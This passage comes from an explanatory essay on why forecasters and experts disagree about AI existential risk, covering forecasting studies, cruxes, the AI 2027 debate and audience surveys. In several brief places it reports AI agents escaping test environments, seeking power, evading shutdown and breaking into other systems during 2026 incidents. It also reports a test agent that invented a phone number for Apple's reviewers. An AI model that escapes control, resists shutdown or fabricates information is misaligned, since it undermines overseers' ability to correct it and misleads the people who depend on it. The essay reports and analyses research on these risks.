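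The project had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the five-point fall it caused. Worried people who took no part may also have become more hopeful that spring. The researchers had also chosen participants for their extreme views, so, as in Dallas, some might have given milder answers the second time even without the discussions. The discussions could have had almost no effect on the concerned group.

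The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, which would not require killing the last survivors. The median skeptic put the probability at 1 percent, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant put it at 32 percent, so the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

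Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had engaged too little or misunderstood each other. To test this, they asked everyone at the end to give the three best arguments for each side, then compared the arguments people gave for the opposing side with those its own members gave.

Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong quickly for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is very hard. They gave little weight to theories without real examples and thought that people could probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants reproduced most of these arguments.

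Skeptics, in turn, knew that their opponents worried about the speed of progress and about companies cutting corners to win a race. They also mentioned the difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Several cited instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The researchers call their results moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement.

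A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The omission is less serious than it looks, because only one concerned participant put the argument that way in the final survey. But others had made it to skeptics on the forum and in a call, so the skeptics probably heard it and did not count it among the three best arguments.

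The test was also easier than an ideological Turing test, because the researchers judged the match themselves instead of asking blind judges to spot the impostors. They did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some said unprompted that it had not. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. The researchers had not asked about this at the start, so the answers don't show whether eight weeks of argument made people like each other more or less.

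### How a crux works

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some events in the next few years should settle part of the argument. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour.

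Say that Nadia puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. A possible crux is whether testers will find a particular dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030, and she gives this a 25 percent chance. If they find it, she will raise her forecast to 35 percent. If they don't, she will lower it to 15 percent. Her average forecast after learning the answer is

0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 8.75 + 11.25 = 20 percent,

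which is where she started. This has to be so for anyone who is consistent. If Nadia expected the answer to leave her more worried on average, she would already have a reason to be more worried today. She can expect her forecast to change, but not in a direction she knows beforehand.

A good crux therefore reduces her uncertainty. A standard measure of uncertainty for a forecast *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50 percent. Nadia's figures below use base-10 logarithms.

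| | Chance | Her forecast | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 20% | 0.217 |
| If the answer is yes | 25% | 35% | 0.281 |
| If the answer is no | 75% | 15% | 0.184 |
| Average after the answer | | 20% | 0.208 |

A yes would leave Nadia less certain than before, but on average the answer would reduce her uncertainty by about 0.009. Rosenberg and colleagues call this average reduction the value of information. They divide it by the reduction she would get from a perfect oracle, 0.217, which is the most any question could achieve. Her crux scores about 4 percent. In the study, the median concerned participant's own best crux scored 5.3 percent, and the median skeptic's scored 9.5 percent.

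### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

To see whether a crux would reduce disagreement, the researchers had to consider two people's forecasts together. Suppose Nadia, whose forecast would be 35 percent after a yes and 15 percent after a no, argues with Paul, who puts catastrophe at 0.1 percent whatever the testers find. Paul gives a yes only a 5 percent chance, so he expects her forecast to average 0.05 × 35 + 0.95 × 15, or 16 percent. That is four points closer to his, while she expects to stay where she is on average. If they agreed about the chance of a yes, neither could expect the gap in percentage points to shrink.

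For each of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the researchers scored every question using a value between the two participants' probabilities (the geometric mean of the odds). The best crux for 49 of the pairs was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

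The middle-ranked pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Chance of a yes | Forecast now | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Yael and the skeptic are 22.7 points apart. A yes on the best crux would make both more worried (parallel updating), but Yael much more so, which would widen the gap to about 30 points. A no would narrow it to about 19 points. Weighted by a combined 22 percent chance of a yes, the average gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The researchers' logarithmic score gives a slightly larger reduction of 5.35 percent, which they translate into 1.2 points. The crux reduces expected disagreement mostly because concerned people would become less worried if the answer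 were no.

Skeptics could hardly have expected any crux to change their forecasts much. Someone at 0.1 percent can have at most a 10 percent chance of ever rising to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. Also, only a small part of the time to 2100 will have passed by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better cruxes may exist, and they didn't ask how people would react if several came true together. The 5 percent is therefore the effect of the best single question they found, and a series of surprising events might have a larger effect.

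The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't balance as Nadia's did.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system that has sought power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
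| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would not react at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. One explained that since these researchers "don't convince me now", a later change of view might not matter either. Both groups expect the researchers not to change their minds, which would make the concerned somewhat more worried and leave the skeptics' views unchanged, so the two groups would disagree more.

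Participants probably meant that when people whose judgment they trust change their minds, something must have persuaded them, not that they would copy their friends. But the two sides trust different people.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their forecast after learning whether the government required tests of AI models or whether AI had become a partisan issue. On other topics, even very bad news would make only a limited difference. If AI caused two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median skeptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.3 percent.

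### Disagreement over the long run

The groups might also have agreed about the next few years but expected different things later. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 someone would develop AI able to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant thinking tasks. The median probability was 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, while three skeptics said never.

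Skeptics gave several reasons for this gap of four centuries. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. The physical abilities an AI needs to control resources may lag behind its mental ones. Companies or governments might also hold a powerful system back. The median skeptic gave this a 20 percent chance by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave it 4 percent.

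At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
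| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned put the risk at 40 percent and skeptics put it at 30. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long run. The groups do agree more here, and several skeptics said that their own low forecasts were still worryingly high. But the question is much broader than the one that divided them. The median forecast that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned and 0.02 percent among skeptics. People with similar forecasts for the next thousand years can also want very different policies this decade.

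Even very rapid economic growth, which seems central to the dispute, would not have settled it. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070, far faster than ever before. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 43 percent and the skeptics 2 percent, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But when asked how such growth would affect the risk of AI catastrophe, ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said unchanged. Some thought rapid growth would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI had arrived.

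### Two views of the burden of proof

The remaining explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and rarely follows anyone's theory. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several steps, and they started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans were about to die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

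One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described the difference as a choice of default. Skeptics list the things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If a catastrophe requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, which is close to the median skeptic's forecast. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 59 percent. Two people could therefore agree about every safeguard and still be as far apart as the most extreme participants in the study. None of the cruxes for 2030 directly addressed which default is right.

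This part of the analysis rests on the researchers' reading of forum posts, calls and survey answers, and they present it as a set of observations. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about its meaning. One objected that the concerned participants may trust long arguments only about AI, which would make the difference special pleading rather than a worldview. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it in steps, while people who expect continuity can point to history. A skeptical reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them. He thought it was a very bad sign for the argument that people with a strong record of prediction had not been persuaded.

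### Whose forecasts were better?

That last argument depends on how good the superforecasters' judgment is about AI in particular. Some evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

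| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

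In 2022, the experts expected an AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The superforecasters were therefore further off on AI progress, where their skepticism matters most.

Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

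The correlations between people's accuracy scores and their forecasts of long-term risk for 2100 were also close to zero, so neither side can use this evidence to discredit the other. The skeptics of 2023 came from the tournament, but the institute recruited the concerned group separately, so we can infer little from this check about the 11 people in that group.

### Have any of the cruxes come true?

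The cruxes resolve at the end of 2030, but AI agents had already acted outside the limits set for them in several incidents during 2026. These incidents are most relevant to whether METR or a similar group will find the three dangerous abilities. They don't settle that question by themselves, because a testing group must conclude that leading models have all three. An agent that gets out of a test environment has shown something about evading control, but it may not have shown that it could support itself or survive determined attempts to turn it off.

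The wording is also ambiguous enough that two people who watched the same events could easily disagree about whether the answer was yes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong found several of the definitions confusing. He thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the rest, because the largest models run on specialized hardware and meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

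The question about developers disabling or destroying a power-seeking system may be closer to a yes. Its definition of power-seeking includes hacking, gathering large amounts of computing power and avoiding attempts to curtail the system, if the AI does these things on its own initiative. An agent that broke into another organization's computers without instructions would probably qualify. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, which must have cost at least $10 million to develop. Pausing its training to improve the safeguards may not count.

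Participants' predictions about themselves suggest that even a clear yes would leave most of the disagreement in place. The median skeptic expected to raise their estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent if developers moved against a power-seeking system, and to 1 percent if METR found the three abilities. Some concerned participants expected to become less worried after such a finding, because it would mean the tests had worked and given a warning in time.

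These are people's guesses in 2023 about how they would react to future events, and they may be wrong. A skeptic who hears about a real incident, with details and victims, may be more shaken than his ten-minute forecast suggested, or he may find reasons why the case doesn't count. Forecasting in the 2022 tournament closed on October 31, and the institute said afterwards that it planned to run the tournament again. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show whether their views have changed as they predicted.

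## What have shorter debates and joint writing about AI risk changed?

Most arguments about AI risk take place in essays, interviews and public events, and are much shorter than the eight-week project of 2023. In 2025, two teams known for opposite forecasts found that they had similar expectations for the next few years, though each kept its view of what comes afterwards. Audiences have also changed their views, usually slightly, and the direction seems to depend on how much of each side's case they hear.

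### A search for near-term disagreement

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they compare AI to electricity and say they expect it to change society gradually. Readers came to treat the two as opposing views.

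That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* team, attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland reworked it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

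The essay lists eleven agreements. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the two teams use for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The table pairs each agreement with what the teams still dispute.

| Both teams accept | Still in dispute |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology | How soon strong AGI will arrive |
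| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all | Whether a laboratory can build it, or whether it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How far benchmark scores carry over to real work |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
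| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other safeguards could control a strong AGI without it |
| AI should not control critical systems now | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| Developers should be transparent and accept audits; governments need technical expertise; the spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
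| A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause such a jump |

The first two agreements are conditional, so people can share them and still disagree widely about what will happen. Suppose Anna and Ben both think society has a 95 percent chance of being transformed if strong AGI arrives within ten years, and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Anna thinks strong AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving in that time, and Ben thinks it has a 5 percent chance. Anna's overall probability of a transformed society is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5, or 68 percent. Ben's is 0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 5, or 9.5 percent.

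The overlap on near-term forecasts is more substantial, but if both teams expect the same things to happen until 2029, seeing them happen can't show which team is right. The teams would disagree as much as before, like Ruth and Omar after reading a study they both consider worthless.

The overlap also depends partly on when the joint essay was written. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen put the median arrival of strong AGI at 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By the time of the essay, they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They attributed the change to recent events and a better model, not to anything Narayanan or Kapoor had said. Even then, according to the essay, they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Nobody reported changing their mind at the workshop, but participants learned what the other side already believed, much like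 de Jong's British voters, who were pleasantly surprised by each other's opinions.

### Talking past each other

The two teams had found written argument much less productive. In July 2025, Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor for the *AI 2027* team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". His team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that most claims about what it can't do would no longer matter. He wrote that this was the key disagreement for his team but "something of a sideshow" for Narayanan and Kapoor.

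Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that he mostly talked past them. They had said little about self-improvement because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the AI, where a better design could not remove them. For example, a hospital still has to change its procedures, and a regulator still has to approve the result. They conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened, but they did not think the dispute depended on it.

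Narayanan and Kapoor's best example concerns forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor meant people with training and tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do, so they thought his argument about biology missed the point. After several readings, they still couldn't tell where they and Alexander agreed.

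In their account, a worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. Someone who interprets one statement from an opponent's worldview using his own assumptions will think the opponent is clueless. The *AI 2027* team kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offered no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor thought detailed scenarios that far ahead made sense only to people who already shared the *AI 2027* team's view.

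This theory can protect a position from criticism, since its holder can treat any objection as a misunderstanding. But the two sides do seem to read the same kind of evidence differently, even about the present. To show how fast AI spreads, Alexander cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes including transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that each side seemed to become more certain as more evidence came out, which is roughly what the students in Lord and colleagues' death penalty study reported.

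Narayanan and Kapoor recommend moderated conversations instead, and said they had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They say that people can correct a misreading immediately, and feel freer to ask stupid questions when they know the recording will be edited. This is their impression, not the result of a test. The joint essay gives it some support, because Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with both teams.

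### Did the promised metrics appear?

At the end of the joint essay, its authors said they were working together on metrics that would help show in advance which of the two futures was coming. The AI Futures Project has published many posts since then, but none has a title announcing joint metrics.

The nearest thing to it came from one side of the debate. In spring 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced a project called CRUX ("Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations"). Its 17 researchers, including Narayanan, have a range of expectations about AI, but none wrote *AI 2027*. They give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and study what happens in detail.

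In the first test, an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on development and submission, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of its login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the second study had agents write research papers, which the human graders rejected. The CRUX researchers recorded their predictions before the agents started, a good practice that resembles the written predictions Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman recommended to scientific rivals. But predictions from both teams would have done more to settle this dispute.

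Tests of this kind may also fail to settle the dispute because the two teams respond to different evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a member of the *AI 2027* team named results that would change their forecasts, including a sharp acceleration in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to change slowly even if capabilities advance quickly, and have written that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. They do accept that their claims about other barriers would come under more strain if agents crossed certain thresholds.

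The same results can support opposing views of a forecast. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team estimated that the speed-up people get from AI had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted for that point, while the leading companies' revenue had reached 80 percent. Someone who thinks revenue shows how useful a technology is will see a forecast that is nearly on track, while someone who looks at how much faster people work will see one that is failing.

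Meanwhile the *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved away from the other side's again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, had put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By that he means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August the project reported slightly shorter timelines again, and titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

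If that headline reflects the team's median forecast, the fourth agreement in the joint essay may have stopped holding within about a year. The policy agreements depend less on dates, and both teams wrote that these measures made sense whichever team was right about the future.

### Testing written arguments on the public

Unlike people with published forecasts, most members of the public have no reputation to protect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal test of whether arguments for AI risk change ordinary Americans' views. The organizers asked participants how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the first question again.

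In the main round, with about 500 people, 20 percent (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would still occur about one time in 15.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it among the three most compelling arguments, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. AI Impacts concluded that much of the change in estimates may be noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

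Estimates rose most after arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about a new and more capable kind of agent, including the comparison with a second intelligent species, came next. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it often. It included the claim that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", and a reader suggested that this figure may have lowered the estimates of people who had started with a higher one.

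In an earlier round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. A split of 21 to 7 would be unlikely by chance. Estimates rose overall in the two later rounds, which had no counterarguments. The organizers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. The counterarguments also came last, without replies, and a reader's proposal to add replies remains untested.

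### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an audience that came to hear the case for worrying about AI. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions afterward.

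About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares recorded the midpoint of each, so the median jumped 20 points when it moved from the 40–60 range to the next one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer.

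The table divides people by how much they said they had already heard about the topic. It omits the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

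People who had heard only a little about the topic were the most likely to raise their estimates, and they gained the most confidence in their answers. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. These numbers are far too small to show that experts became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could get more from the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that most of them had heard Soares's case before, so the talk gave them little reason to change their estimates.

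Newcomers and experts in the audience gave similar estimates before the event. Afterwards, people who knew more about the subject tended to give lower estimates than those who knew less. So the event seems to have increased disagreement between the two groups, while raising the average estimate.

Several things make these results weak evidence about persuasion. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. No control group attended a different talk, and people answered the second survey right after this one, when some may have felt they ought to agree. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded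 development.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, against two opponents of equal standing, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Audience support for the motion fell from about 67 percent to about 64 percent during the debate. This change is too small to support much of a conclusion on its own, and the totals don't show how many people switched in each direction. Still, the worried side lost a little ground against two committed skeptics in Toronto, whereas it gained ground at Harvard, where a moderator raised the objections.

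### Which premises divide the two camps?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of large language models to find where guests' arguments about AI diverge in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of the pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

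For each of these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares how often each type of premise appears in the arguments with how often it is the root of a disagreement. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
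| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely, are a typical pair. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks the history of countermeasures doesn't apply, because an existential failure allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see it as a process that can develop in ways its makers don't foresee.

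Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make a moral dispute look like a factual one. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, and these inferences made up about 42 percent of all the value premises in the data, so the result depends partly on how well the models guessed. The guests in these pairs also never answered one another, and some of the contradictions might disappear in a real conversation. But the 2023 collaboration gave people two months to bring out hidden differences, and it didn't trace the dispute to moral aims either.

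Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division in a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The table shows average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

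| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups were fairly close on whether advanced AI will want to preserve itself, but much further apart on whether people could turn it off. This suggests that they disagree less about what AI will want than about whether people could stop it. However, safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of the sample, and most came from one fellowship program, so their averages are rough. About 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied.

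Many of these experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58 percent said the same of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar with some technical concepts in machine learning.

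Field argues that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, 15 percent thought that we can always switch AI off, against 41 percent of the rest. But the link is generally weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worried people may also learn the terms because they are worried. And people can know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

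Field also tested whether reading changes opinions by randomly giving people one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Reading for less than five minutes is also a weak test of whether ignorance causes skepticism. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had far more exposure to the arguments, and as a group they barely changed their views.
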